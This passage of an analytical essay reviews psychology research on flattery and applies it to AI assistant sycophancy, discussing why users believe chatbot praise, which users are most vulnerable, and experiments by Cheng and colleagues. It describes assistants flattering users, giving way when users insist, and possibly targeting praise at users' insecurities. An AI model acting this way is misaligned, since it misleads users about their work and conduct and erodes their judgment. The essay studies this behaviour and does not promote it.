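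An example with invented numbers shows why the doubt is reasonable. Suppose half of all student essays are good, and an honest reader praises 90% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones. A student who gets praise from this reader can be 82% confident that the essay is good. If there is an even chance that the reader instead praises everything, the same praise supports only 61% confidence. If the reader certainly praises everything, the praise gives the student no information about the essay, so confidence should stay at 50% rather than fall.

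A teaching video from JoVE describes two ways skilled flatterers get around the dilemma. They can agree with the target on key issues and disagree on minor ones, which makes the agreement look independent. They can also avoid vague or excessive compliments and praise something the target wants approval for but isn't fully confident about. The second method requires knowing the target fairly well.

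Often neither the flatterer nor the target recognizes the flattery. Vonk writes that many people ingratiate themselves without being aware of it, and that their targets are less suspicious than observers are. Neither has much reason to look closer, because the flatterer gets a favour and the target gets to think well of themselves. Jones called this the "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in an old psychological sense to describe thinking ruled by wishes.

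### How large the effect is

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled the research on how ingratiation affects its targets and observers. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on liking. A manager may therefore come to like a flattering employee without concluding that the employee does good work.

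Gordon's averages for each tactic appear in *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online guide for people who want to earn more so they can give more away. The averages come from 69 studies and use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| Tactic | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the target's opinions | 0.23 |
| Presenting oneself well | 0.15 |
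| Several tactics, or a free choice of tactic | 0.10 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

These effects are modest. With a d of 0.31, a randomly chosen flattered person will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen unflattered person about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For favours, the figure is about 51%.

Different ways of presenting oneself well have very different effects. Modesty had an effect of 0.77 and apologizing for poor performance 0.59, while self-promotion had a negative effect (−0.17). Each estimate rests on only part of the research, so the exact values deserve less weight than the ranking. Still, they suggest that a chatbot may win users over more effectively by apologizing whenever they object than by complimenting them.

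Flattery was the best tactic with superiors, peers and subordinates, and its lead over the other tactics was greatest with superiors. This is compatible with Jones's dilemma, because the comparison is between tactics used on the same kind of target, and superiors should be more suspicious than other targets. Flattery can please a boss more than favours do even if bosses are harder to please than peers.

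Whether the target notices the flattery matters more. Ingratiation had a weaker effect when the target noticed it, although the effect did not fall to zero. Effects were also much larger in laboratory studies than in field studies, where the average effect was negative. In Gordon's analysis, the setting no longer predicted the size of the effect after controlling for how transparent the ingratiation was. Flattery may therefore fail at work because it is easier to see through there. Colleagues have more time to notice the flattery than strangers who meet for an hour, and long acquaintance may matter only for that reason. The laboratory and field results come from different studies, though, and office studies differ from laboratory studies in many other ways.

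Flattery sometimes succeeds at work. The same guide reports a review of 23 studies by Higgins and colleagues in which ingratiation correlated 0.23 with career success, nearly as much as rational argument did (0.26). Political skill, the ability to read a situation and choose a suitable way of influencing people, may partly explain why flattery works for some people and not others. Entrepreneur describes a study of 98 college interns who took a test of this skill and reported how often they flattered and deferred to their supervisors. Among interns who lacked the skill, those who ingratiated themselves more were liked less and received lower performance ratings.

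### Why targets believe what onlookers doubt

In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Vonk studied the gap between targets and observers in a series of experiments with college students. According to ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, the students generally liked people who complimented them whether or not they thought the compliments were true. Vonk's explanation was that flattery feels good even to someone who knows it isn't entirely accurate.

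*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) collects several other reasons from the literature. People find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and a compliment can make them feel they owe something in return. Most people also already have a good opinion of themselves, so flattery seems accurate to them and they don't ask why the speaker offered it. Observers get none of the pleasure and feel no debt, so when they see a subordinate praising someone who controls promotions, they conclude that the subordinate is trying to win favor.

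Observers judge the target of flattery as well as the flatterer. In seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues found that people often regarded a leader who granted favours to a flatterer as naive. They also thought such leaders less competent, felt less committed to them and considered the organization less fair. Managers therefore have a reason to be careful about rewarding flattery in public.

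Observers can also misjudge flattery. Four experiments in *Observing flattery*, a later paper by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, supported the idea that observers compare themselves with the person being praised and feel envy. This produced a negative automatic reaction even when the praise seemed sincere. Vonk had earlier described a "slime effect", in which likeable behaviour towards superiors arouses suspicion and dislike. Observers may doubt some praise that is deserved. The gap between targets and observers shows that being the target changes a person's judgment, but it does not show how much each side errs.

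### Does low self-esteem protect against flattery?

In 1978, Colman and Olver compared two predictions about how people with low self-esteem respond to flattery. According to self-enhancement theory, they should like a flatterer more than others do, because they get little approval and have the most to gain from it. Consistency theory holds that people accept flattery when it matches their opinion of themselves, so people with low self-esteem should like a flatterer less than others do.

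In the 1987 experiment by Swann and colleagues, a negative self-view made students doubt the praise but did not make them like the flatterer any less. This result fits neither prediction about liking.

Having a reason to resist flattery may matter as much as self-esteem. In *When flattery gets you nowhere*, Gagne, Khan and colleagues (2008) studied people who received positive feedback from an attractive potential partner. Single people took the flattery as genuine. Among people already dating someone, those with low self-esteem protected their relationship by discounting the flattery, and those with high self-esteem did so by rating the other person as less attractive. Since single people with low self-esteem also believed the praise, low self-esteem apparently made people sceptical only when believing it would have threatened something they valued. A student rarely has a comparable reason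 to resist an AI assistant's praise for an essay.

### Flattery that people see through

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Chan and Sengupta also tested flattery that hardly anyone could mistake for sincere. Participants read a leaflet for a new department store that praised their sense of style, though it came from people who had never met them. *Flattery Will Get You Far*, in Scientific American, reports that participants overwhelmingly recognized the leaflet as flattery meant to sell clothes.

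The researchers hypothesized that a person can hold two attitudes towards the same flatterer. One is automatic and comes from the pleasure of the compliment. The other is considered and allows for the flatterer's motive. On this account, correcting for the motive does not erase the automatic attitude. In one experiment described by HKUST (2010), the researchers' university in Hong Kong, some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had no time limit. The hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. Similarly, in the previous section's experiments on choosing a partner, people with negative self-views favoured the flattering partner when they had no time to think.

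In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later.

The immediate result is close to what the invented essay reader would recommend. People saw that the praise was uninformative and split almost evenly between the stores. After three days, they seem to have stopped correcting for the praise but kept the pleasant association. One simpler explanation is that a leaflet full of compliments is easier to remember than an ordinary one. Under either explanation, a flatterer gains from waiting, and a test that asks for people's opinions straight away will underestimate the effect.

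Hurried answers are also an imperfect measure of an automatic attitude, because a person with five seconds still answers deliberately, only less carefully. But Scientific American reports that the quick ratings predicted whether participants said they would shop at the store or join its club better than the considered ratings did. These were stated intentions, not actual behaviour, and at least one of the studies was small. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* mentions 55 students, whom the researchers questioned again after three days.

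In a further experiment, participants read unfavourable information about the store, such as its high prices and limited range. This lowered their considered opinion of the store but not their automatic attitude. The researchers also found that flattery affected the automatic attitude less when participants first wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, and more when they wrote about something they wanted to change.

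This last finding suggests that self-critical people are not immune to flattery, since dwelling on a fault made it more effective, at least on the automatic attitude. It does not refute self-verification theory, because writing about a fault for a few minutes does not create a settled self-view. Both lines of research could be right if self-critical people disbelieve a compliment but are still drawn to its source. Flattery could then keep people using an assistant even when they don't believe the praise. For example, a student who dismisses "superb essay" might still open the same app a few days later.

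### Computers that flatter

The first well-known test of flattery by machines came long before chatbots. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave each person one of three kinds of feedback:

- sincere praise, which participants believed to reflect their performance;
- flattery, meaning praise that participants knew had no connection with their performance;
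- generic feedback, without praise.

People who were flattered felt better than those who got generic feedback. They also rated the interaction and the computer more favourably and thought they had performed better. Their responses resembled those of people who got sincere praise.

Most surprisingly, the participants rated their own performance higher after praise they knew was empty. The computer would have praised them however they did, so its praise gave them no reason to think better of their performance. Their better mood may have influenced all their other answers, in which case they need not have believed the computer.

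With 13 or 14 people in each condition, though, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. A difference between two groups of that size is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, more than double Gordon's average for human flattery. So either computer flattery was unusually powerful in this task or chance inflated the estimates, as often happens in small studies that report significant results. The similarity between sincere praise and flattery is even weaker evidence, since the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The experiment also had no human flatterer. Fogg and Nass compared their results with the earlier literature and concluded that computers and people can produce the same general effects.

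A later experiment tested when flattery by computers works, since it might not work equally well in every form and on every user. People played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers, and received either strictly factual feedback or the same feedback plus praise. The computer either spoke or appeared as text with a cartoon character, and seemed either male or female. Du and colleagues think such studies suggest that people respond to AI sycophancy much as they do to human flattery, because they treat computers as social actors without thinking about it. There is more direct evidence for today's chatbots, including Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreeable replies raise trust on average.

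### How an assistant differs from a human flatterer

The computers of the 1990s delivered fixed compliments, while an AI assistant can discuss a user's essay for an hour. Some differences between such an assistant and a human flatterer make flattery more likely to work, and others make it less likely.

Unlike an employee hoping for a promotion, an AI assistant has no visible motive for flattery. A visible motive normally makes people suspicious, so the assistant's praise should be easier to believe. Users may know that the company behind it wants them to keep subscribing, but that motive is distant, and people reacted favourably to the department store's flattery even though its motive was blatant.

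Training can produce an AI system that praises weak work without wanting anything, so its lack of a motive is not a sign of honesty. Users who look only for a motive will miss the problem. Looking for a motive usually works with people, because those with nothing to gain seldom flatter. In the invented essay example, the value of praise depends on how often the reader praises weak essays, whatever the reader's reasons.

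Status is harder to assess. Du and colleagues describe the assistant as a service provider whose role leads people to expect deference. This resembles a subordinate flattering a superior, and some experimental evidence suggests that people with power discount praise from others more than equals do. But Du and colleagues also point out that users may treat an assistant as an expert, a collaborator or a confidant, sometimes within one conversation. Someone who uses it as a secretary may discount its compliments. Its praise should carry more weight with a student who uses it as a tutor, because the student has asked for a judgment from a source that seems to know more than they do.

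An assistant can also keep flattering for longer than a person, who gets tired, runs out of things to admire, or gets what they wanted and stops. It can be as enthusiastic about the fortieth draft as about the first. More exposure gives flattery more chances to work, but it also gives the user more chances to notice that the assistant praises every draft. Gordon's results on transparency suggest that noticing this would weaken the effect, and Chan and Sengupta's suggest that some of it would remain.

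The way assistants give in to users may disguise their sycophancy. Du and colleagues write that AI sycophancy is mostly reactive, appearing after the user has stated a view, whereas a skilled human flatterer creates occasions for praise. They also describe models that start with a counterargument and give way when the user insists. A user could easily believe that a good argument had persuaded the assistant, whereas immediate agreement would look like eagerness to please. Human flatterers achieve a similar effect when they disagree on minor points to make their agreement look independent, but the assistant does so without planning to.

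How much an assistant knows about its target can vary widely. The store's leaflet gave everyone the same compliments, but an assistant that has a student's essay can praise the quotation in the second paragraph, which avoids the vagueness that gives flattery away. In a first conversation, it still knows little about the student. Du and colleagues contrast human flatterers, who adjust to a superior's personality over repeated meetings, with AI systems whose sycophancy comes from statistical tendencies applied to all topics and users. By that description, a chatbot without memory is a rather clumsy flatterer, like the interns who lacked political skill. If it learned where a particular user wants approval and feels unsure, it could direct praise there, and this difference should increase the effect of flattery most. The same knowledge would help an assistant that was trying to be fair, because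 encouragement is also most useful there.

Finally, conversations with an assistant usually have no audience. Du and colleagues note that human flattery often takes place in front of others, who may ridicule it. When a chatbot calls a business plan brilliant, the user can enjoy the praise without risking ridicule or looking naive. Privacy should therefore make flattery more effective, unless the user shows the conversation to someone else.

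Privacy also affects how researchers should interpret their experiments. The people who rated chatbots for the Social Sycophancy Scale were reading other users' conversations. They disliked obsequious replies, as the ingratiation literature would predict for observers, but the users who received those replies may have liked them much more.

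## Who should be most vulnerable to a flattering assistant?

Who is most vulnerable depends on which effect of flattery we consider. People who are unsure of their abilities, or who already think very highly of themselves, should be most likely to believe an assistant's praise. People with firmly negative self-views should believe it less, but some of them may come back for it more often, and it may still harm them. These predictions come from research on how children and adults respond to praise from other people or from themselves, and experiments with chatbots could prove them wrong.

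### Doubters can change their minds too

Suppose an assistant praises every essay, but students mistake it for the honest reader in the earlier example, who praises 90% of good essays and 20% of weak ones. The effect of the praise then depends on what a student already thought of the essay.

| Confidence that the essay is good, before praise | After praise | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
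| 80% | 95% | 15 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 |
| 20% | 53% | 33 |
| 5% | 19% | 14 |

The self-critical student who starts at 20% changes their opinion more than twice as much as the confident student who starts at 80%, but still ends up much less convinced. A study would therefore find the confident student more susceptible if it measured how much people believe the praise, but the self-critical student more susceptible if it measured how much their opinion changed. Praise has little effect on a student who starts at 5%, because that student is so sure the essay is weak.

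These figures assume that the students don't change their opinion of the assistant, but self-verification theory predicts that some will. In the 1987 experiment by Swann and colleagues, students with negative self-views thought the critic was a more competent judge than the person who praised them. A user who similarly thought a flattering assistant was a poor judge would discount its praise, so the figures for the doubtful students are probably too high.

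### Predictions for five kinds of user

Each entry below is a predicted effect of a flattering reply compared with a fair one.

| User | Liking | Belief | Return | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure high self-esteem | Small rise | Small rise from a high level | Little change | May skip a revision, but may also try harder tasks |
| Narcissism | Large rise | Small rise from a very high level | More often, while praise is easy to get | Ignores faults in the work |
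| Self-worth that depends on approval | Large rise | Moderate rise | More often, especially after a setback | Chooses work that will win approval |
| Uncertain self-views | Moderate rise | Large rise | More often, for further verdicts | Acts on the assistant's judgment |
| Firmly negative self-views | Theories disagree | Small rise from a low level | Theories disagree | May revise anyway, but avoids harder tasks |

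People with secure high self-esteem think well of themselves without needing constant confirmation. They should accept praise easily because it fits their self-view, but they have little to gain from another compliment. If they favoured a flattering assistant as strongly as people who depend on approval do, a need for approval would not explain why people return to flattery.

Narcissism combines a sense of superiority and entitlement with a craving for admiration, and it is only loosely related to self-esteem. In *Praise Addiction in Children*, Brummelman, Grapsas and Wiers (2025) found a correlation of 0.11 between narcissism and self-esteem among 221 children aged 7 to 13 at a Dutch science museum. The children played a reaction-time game while a supposed webmaster praised them ten times, twice or never. The more narcissistic the children were, the more they wanted praise at every stage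 (correlations of 0.32 to 0.39), however much they had already received.

The children could then earn compliments by pressing a key. The first compliment took one press, the second two, the third four, and so on up to 2,048 presses for the twelfth. Narcissistic children did not press more than others, and among children who continued after the first compliment, the narcissistic ones pressed less. Perhaps they felt entitled to praise without working for it. A user only has to send a message to get praise from an assistant, so this reluctance would not protect them.

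Narcissistic users therefore face the opposite risk from self-critical ones, because they both want the praise and believe it. A student who doubts that their essay is "superb" may reread it and notice that the claim about shop income has no figures behind it, while a narcissistic student sees no need to reread it. If this is right, narcissism should predict a stronger preference for the flattering reply even among people with equal self-esteem.

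Some people's sense of worth rises and falls with approval, whether their self-esteem is usually high or low. In *Self-Esteem and "If... Then" Contingencies of Interpersonal Acceptance*, Baldwin and Sinclair (1996) argue that self-esteem depends partly on whether people see acceptance as conditional on success. Someone who does would probably be strongly affected by each compliment and look for another after a failure.

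The museum study offers some indirect support. Parents filled in a questionnaire about "praise addiction", meaning constant praise-seeking, putting praise ahead of other activities, and distress when it doesn't come. Children with higher scores pressed the key more often, though the correlation was only 0.19. They also had slightly lower self-esteem (−0.16), but this link was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Self-esteem was unrelated to key-pressing (−0.01). Reliance on praise may therefore be a better predictor of praise-seeking than self-esteem is. It is unclear whether such people would value a chatbot's approval, since someone who longs for a parent's approval may not care about praise from software.

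People with uncertain self-views have little to compare praise with. The closest test of this used anagrams, a task at which few people have a settled opinion of their own ability. In *Self-Esteem Maintenance Processes*, Josephs, Bosson and Jacobs (2003) gave 15 anagrams to 144 students who had scored in the top or bottom quarter on self-esteem. Some students got the hardest anagrams first, so that they noticed themselves speeding up, while others got them in random order. The experimenter then looked at a screen and, regardless of how the student had performed, either said that the student had done really well on a couple near the end or made a neutral remark.

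| Rated improvement (1–9) | Low self-esteem | High self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, neutral remark | 5.27 | 5.14 |
| Random order, praise | 7.41 | 7.43 |
| Noticeable speeding up, neutral remark | 5.40 | 7.04 |

Low self-esteem barely protected the students from unearned praise by someone who seemed to have seen their results, but it did make them disregard their own progress. A self-critical user who is new to a task might therefore ignore their own evidence and rely on the assistant's assessment, which would make them very easy to mislead.

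This experiment compared levels of self-esteem but did not measure certainty, so it supports the prediction only indirectly. In the 1987 experiment, certainty made no difference. A better test would compare users with equally negative views of their writing to check whether the less certain ones believe the assistant more.

Studies disagree even about whether people with firmly negative self-views like those who praise them. The students in the 1987 experiment liked the person who praised them whatever their self-view. But van Schie, Whiting and Grenyer (2024), in *How negative self-views may interfere with building positive relationships*, found something different among 43 students with moderate to high levels of borderline personality features, which include a disturbed sense of self and difficult relationships. After an interview, every student saw the same 45 words, such as "kind", "practical"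 and "boring", which three panel members had supposedly chosen to describe that student.

Students with more negative self-views reported lower mood after positive words and felt less drawn to the panel member who mostly praised them. The sample was small and unusual, but this result may be compatible with the 1987 one, because the "negative" group in that study had scored close to the middle of the scale. Praise may please people who are mildly self-critical but put off those with a more deeply negative view of themselves.

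### Harm from praise that people doubt

A person who rejects praise might ignore it, or might start listing reasons why it is wrong and feel worse. Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009), in *Positive self-statements*, tested the second possibility with praise that people gave themselves. According to National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking*, 68 students, half of them with low self-esteem, spent four minutes writing down their thoughts. Half of each group also told themselves "I am a lovable person" each time a doorbell rang, every 15 seconds. Among students with low self-esteem, those who repeated the sentence felt worse than those who didn't.

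In a second experiment, 116 students thought about the same sentence. Those with low self-esteem felt worse when they considered only how it was true than when they also considered how it wasn't. Wood's explanation is that when people try to think only positive thoughts and negative ones intrude, they take this as further proof that they don't measure up.

Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, could not reproduce the effect. Their first study had about 225 participants, more than three times as many as the doorbell experiment. The affirmation changed neither mood nor self-esteem, whatever the participants' usual level of self-esteem. This is a serious challenge to the original finding. A second study, with 237 participants, compared affirmations with writing about personal values and found no differences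 immediately or three days later. It is a weaker test because no group went without an exercise.

Even if the original finding held up, it would also be a weak guide to chatbots, because people with low self-esteem distrust their own praise. When Josephs and colleagues asked 74 students how much they would believe various kinds of positive feedback, those with low self-esteem averaged 3.8 out of 7 for feedback from themselves and 5.0 for feedback from others. Those with high self-esteem averaged 5.3 and 5.5. An assistant's compliment comes from outside, so people with low self-esteem may resist it less than an affirmation.

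### Harm from praise that people believe

Praise can also cause harm without provoking disbelief. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 to copy a Van Gogh painting of wild roses. Each child then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful", or did not comment on it. Next, the children chose what to draw from four pairs of figures, one easy and one difficult in each pair. The experimenters told them that they would make more mistakes on the difficult figures but also learn more.

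Children with lower self-esteem chose fewer difficult figures than children with higher self-esteem after the inflated praise, but more after the plain praise. Yet children at all levels of self-esteem found the inflated note as sincere as the others. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that a child who hears that a drawing is incredible may expect to have to meet that standard again, and that children with low self-esteem protect themselves by choosing something easier.

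Adults seem to give inflated praise most often to the children it is likely to discourage. When 712 adults wrote praise for imaginary children, 33% of it was inflated for children with low self-esteem, compared with 18% for those with high self-esteem. When researchers observed 114 parents giving their children arithmetic problems at home, children with lower self-esteem also received more inflated praise, even after the researchers accounted for how many answers were right. An assistant that detects a user's insecurity and responds with encouragement could make the same mistake.

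The evidence for the discouraging effect comes from very few children. Only those whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average reliably chose fewer difficult figures after inflated praise than after plain praise. If self-esteem was normally distributed, that would be about 23 of the 240 children, or eight in each condition. *A Practical Illustration of Methods to Deal with Potential Outliers* (Verkoeijen, Polak and Bouwmeester, 2018) re-analysed the data in twelve ways, and the interaction between praise and self-esteem was no longer statistically significant in six of them.

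That split understates the problem, because five of the analyses that kept the result excluded nobody. For the sixth, the original researchers used a method that is less sensitive to unusual cases. The effect was not statistically significant in any analysis that removed children. Removing the three children with the lowest self-esteem raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.090, and removing the lowest six raised it to 0.371. But the hypothesis is about these children, so leaving them out is not a fair test either. The experiment needed many more children with low self-esteem.

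A later experiment supports part of the account. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) gave 202 children a virtual-reality task in which they had to match a movement, and measured exploration by how much the children varied their movements after a failure. They report that, compared with no praise, modest praise such as "You did well!" encouraged children with lower self-esteem to explore, while inflated praise did not. Modest praise had the opposite effect on children with higher self-esteem. The effects were small. They suggest that inflated praise fails to help children with low self-esteem, not that it harms them.

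Inflated praise can also suggest that the person receiving it has low ability. In a preregistered experiment in *You did incredibly well!*, 79% of children judged a pupil who received inflated praise to be less smart than one who received modest praise. These children were onlookers, though, and those praised in the drawing experiment didn't conclude that the painter thought they had little ability. A user might notice this implication more readily in someone else's conversation with an assistant than in their own.

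Some harm may appear only after a setback. In *The Praise Paradox*, Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016) describe an experiment in which children heard "You're great!", "You did a great job!" or no praise, and then won or lost a game. Praising the child, but not what the child had done, increased shame after losing, especially in children with low self-esteem. Brummelman and colleagues point out that children usually smile when first praised, so adults see the benefit and miss the later harm. A thumbs-up button has the same weakness because it can record that a student liked the praise, but not that the student chose an easier topic the following week.

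### Doubt as a reason to come back

Depressed people who doubt praise can end up seeking more of it. *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* summarizes the psychologist James Coyne's interpersonal theory of depression, in which depressed people ask those close to them for reassurance, receive it, and then doubt that it was genuine. They ask again, until the other person becomes irritated and rejects them. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains that they keep asking because reassurance reduces anxiety for a while, which rewards the asking, but the doubt returns.

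People with low self-esteem also draw broad conclusions from failure but not from success, as Marigold (2007) notes in *More than words*, so one compliment may not change how they see themselves. A student might accept that one essay is good and still feel like a bad writer when starting the next.

In the earlier study of college roommates by Thomas Joiner and colleagues, depressed students sought both more reassurance and more criticism, which fits this cycle. The study is correlational, so it can't establish that depression caused the requests. Evraire, Dozois and Wilde (2022), in *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust*, collected daily diaries from 110 couples and found that people who trusted their partner less sought more reassurance, even after controlling for symptoms of depression. Among women with an anxious attachment style, seeking reassurance was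 also associated with lower trust the next day.

A friend's limited patience normally ends this cycle of reassurance-seeking, but an assistant can answer the same question repeatedly, at any hour, without irritation. This spares the user a painful rejection but may also let the cycle run much longer. The theory predicts that depressed users who doubt an assistant's reassurance will ask for it again more often than those who believe it. If the doubters ask less often or stop using the assistant, the cycle does not carry over to chatbots.

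### Predictors other than self-esteem

Knowledge of the task may matter more than any of these traits. A student who has studied economics can see that one shopkeeper's remark is weak evidence about all the shops in a town, while a student who hasn't must rely on the assistant's opinion of the argument. The same person should therefore be more vulnerable on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. Researchers could test this by giving each participant flattering replies on both kinds of topic. If familiarity made little difference, lack of knowledge would not be the main problem.

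People who trust an AI assistant should find its praise more convincing, but they should also take its criticism seriously. Studies therefore need to check whether trusting users believe flattery in particular or believe everything the assistant tells them.

Sensitivity to motives at least partly protects people from human flatterers, but it may protect them less from an assistant, which has no visible motive. Suspicious users would be better protected if they looked at the pattern of praise, for example by submitting a deliberately poor draft to see whether the assistant praises that too.

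Loneliness should have less effect on whether people believe an assistant's praise than on whether they like the assistant and return to it, because being lonely gives them no particular reason to think an essay is good. A lonely user may value an assistant that is warm and always available while knowing that it praises everyone. However, loneliness and depression often occur together, so a study that measures only one could attribute the other's effect to it.

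### Where the theories disagree

Self-enhancement theory and self-verification theory both predict that confident users will enjoy flattery, so finding that narcissistic users enjoy it would not favour either theory. The two also largely agree that people with negative self-views will find praise less accurate, because self-enhancement theory is mainly about what people want to hear, not whether they believe it.

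The theories make different predictions about which assistant self-critical people will choose. If the desire for praise is stronger, users with firmly negative self-views should like a flattering assistant at least as much as other people do and keep using it. If the desire to have their self-views confirmed is stronger, they should like it less and move to a more critical assistant, as long as that assistant doesn't also seem to reject them. The interpersonal theory of depression predicts that some will keep using the flattering assistant without ever believing its praise. Brummelman's account of standards predicts that users will avoid difficult work after being praised, even if they find the praise sincere.

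Comparing flattering replies with honest ones could not distinguish between these accounts. Suppose a student has written a good essay but firmly believes that they write badly. A flattering reply and a fair one would both contradict that belief, and only an unduly harsh reply would confirm it. To test self-verification with chatbots, researchers would have to measure what people think of their own work beforehand and offer all three kinds of reply.

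## What do chatbot studies show about who is affected?

On average, people who talk to an agreeable chatbot become surer that they are right and want to use it again. No group that researchers have compared so far seems immune, but most of the comparisons are too small to show that everyone is equally affected. The largest published set of moderator tests also left out self-esteem and narcissism, the traits on which the most specific predictions are based.

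### Approval compared with blame

Cheng and colleagues measured how often models side with users, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had found at fault in a dispute. In one scenario, a husband announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either approved of the behaviour or blamed them for it.

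In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after blame, in points on a seven-point scale.

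| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgment were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had a view of what had happened. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a blaming reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

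These experiments had no neutral condition because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The figures therefore combine the effect of approval with the effect of blame, which can obscure individual differences. Suppose two people would each rate themselves 4 after a truly neutral reply. One gives a rating of 5 after approval and 4 after blame, while the other gives 4 after approval and 3 after blame. Both show a difference of one point, but only the first is susceptible to flattery.

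In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, and rated its moral trustworthiness about a point lower on a scale from 0 to 7. But its approval changed their judgments about as much as a supposed person's did, so distrusting the source did not clearly protect them. Similarly, shoppers who recognized the department store's flattery still viewed the store more favorably.

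### Which traits made a difference?

Participants answered ten questions about the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They also reported their attitudes to AI, how much they used it, and their age, gender and race. They did not complete a self-esteem or narcissism scale.

Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, is the closest substitute for low self-esteem. It did not significantly change the effect of approval on any outcome. This is weak evidence about self-views, because the ten-question personality test has only two questions per trait and an anxious person can still think well of themselves.

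Cheng and colleagues tested whether each trait moderated the effect on each of six outcomes in the first experiment and in the live chats. Judging from their corrected significance values, they ran about 22 tests per outcome in the first experiment and 21 per outcome in the live chats, or roughly 258 in all. They found 12 results below the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about 13.

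Only one of the 12 survived correction for the number of tests. In the first experiment, approval increased people's belief that they had been right by an extra 0.31 points for each additional point on the scale of attitudes to AI. This result did not reliably replicate in the live chats (p = 0.08 before correction).

In the same table, approval also reduced willingness to make amends more among people with a positive attitude to AI, with estimates of −0.21 in the first experiment and −0.20 in the live chats. Neither estimate was significant on its own after correction. Together they are about 3.7 standard errors from zero, which would be surprising by chance even allowing for the 130 or so trait-and-outcome pairs examined. The pattern was found after the fact, so it still needs a new test.

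If the pattern is real, it fits the prediction about people who trust AI. But because the comparison was with blame, it can't show whether these people are especially open to flattery or believe everything an AI tells them.

Limited evidence suggests that agreeable people may, surprisingly, be less affected by a chatbot's approval. In the live chats, each additional point of agreeableness reduced the effect of approval on people's intention to return by 0.33. In the first experiment, it reduced the effect on trust in the AI's competence by 0.27. Neither result remained statistically significant after correction. Agreeable people were also more willing to return whichever version they met, perhaps because they are kinder to a critical chatbot.

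In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. For each point of perceived objectivity, approval raised their belief that they had been right by an additional 0.72 points. Perceived objectivity is an opinion of the adviser, not a stable trait, and people presumably formed it after reading the reply. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, since people who were convinced by the reply would be likely to call its source objective.

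Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". That is a reasonable reading of their results, as long as readers don't take it to mean that everyone is equally susceptible.

### Why large differences can go unnoticed

The live-chat experiment had enough people to measure the average effect of approval on their intention to return. The estimate was 0.60 points, more than four times its standard error of 0.14. The standard error for the difference in this effect between men and women was about twice as large, at 0.27.

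Approval increased men's intention to return by an estimated 0.58 points less than women's. Given the shares of men and women in the sample, this implies an increase of about 0.86 points for women and 0.28 for men. A threefold difference would matter to anyone designing an assistant, but this one was not statistically significant after correction, so it may be due to chance.

The same standard error can be used to calculate how often an experiment of this size would detect a real difference between two groups of equal size. The last column applies the stricter threshold that a single real moderator would have to pass if 22 were tested.

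| Effect on return in each group | True difference | Detected without correction | Detected with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.30 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.60 | 60% | 20% |
| 1.20 and 0.00 | 1.20 | 99% | 92% |

With 800 people, the researchers could expect to notice if half the participants were completely immune, but they would usually miss a threefold difference after correcting for multiple tests. Even without that correction, they would need about 5,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the smallest difference in the table.

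Effects in small groups are even harder to detect. A strong version of self-verification theory would roughly predict that approval puts off people with firmly negative self-views as much as it attracts everyone else. If a tenth of users were in this group, and approval changed their intention to return by −0.60 instead of +0.60, the experiment would detect the reversal 73% of the time without correction and 32% with it, assuming that its questionnaire identified the group perfectly. A two-question measure would do worse, because misclassifying people would shrink the measured difference between groups.

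The evidence that groups respond alike is fairly good for judgments about imagined disputes, but poor for whether people return to the chatbot. In the first experiment with imagined disputes, approval changed people's belief that they had been right by two points, and comparisons between equal halves of the sample had a standard error of about 0.23. The researchers would almost certainly have noticed a one-point difference in this effect between two halves. They found no such difference between men and women, for example.

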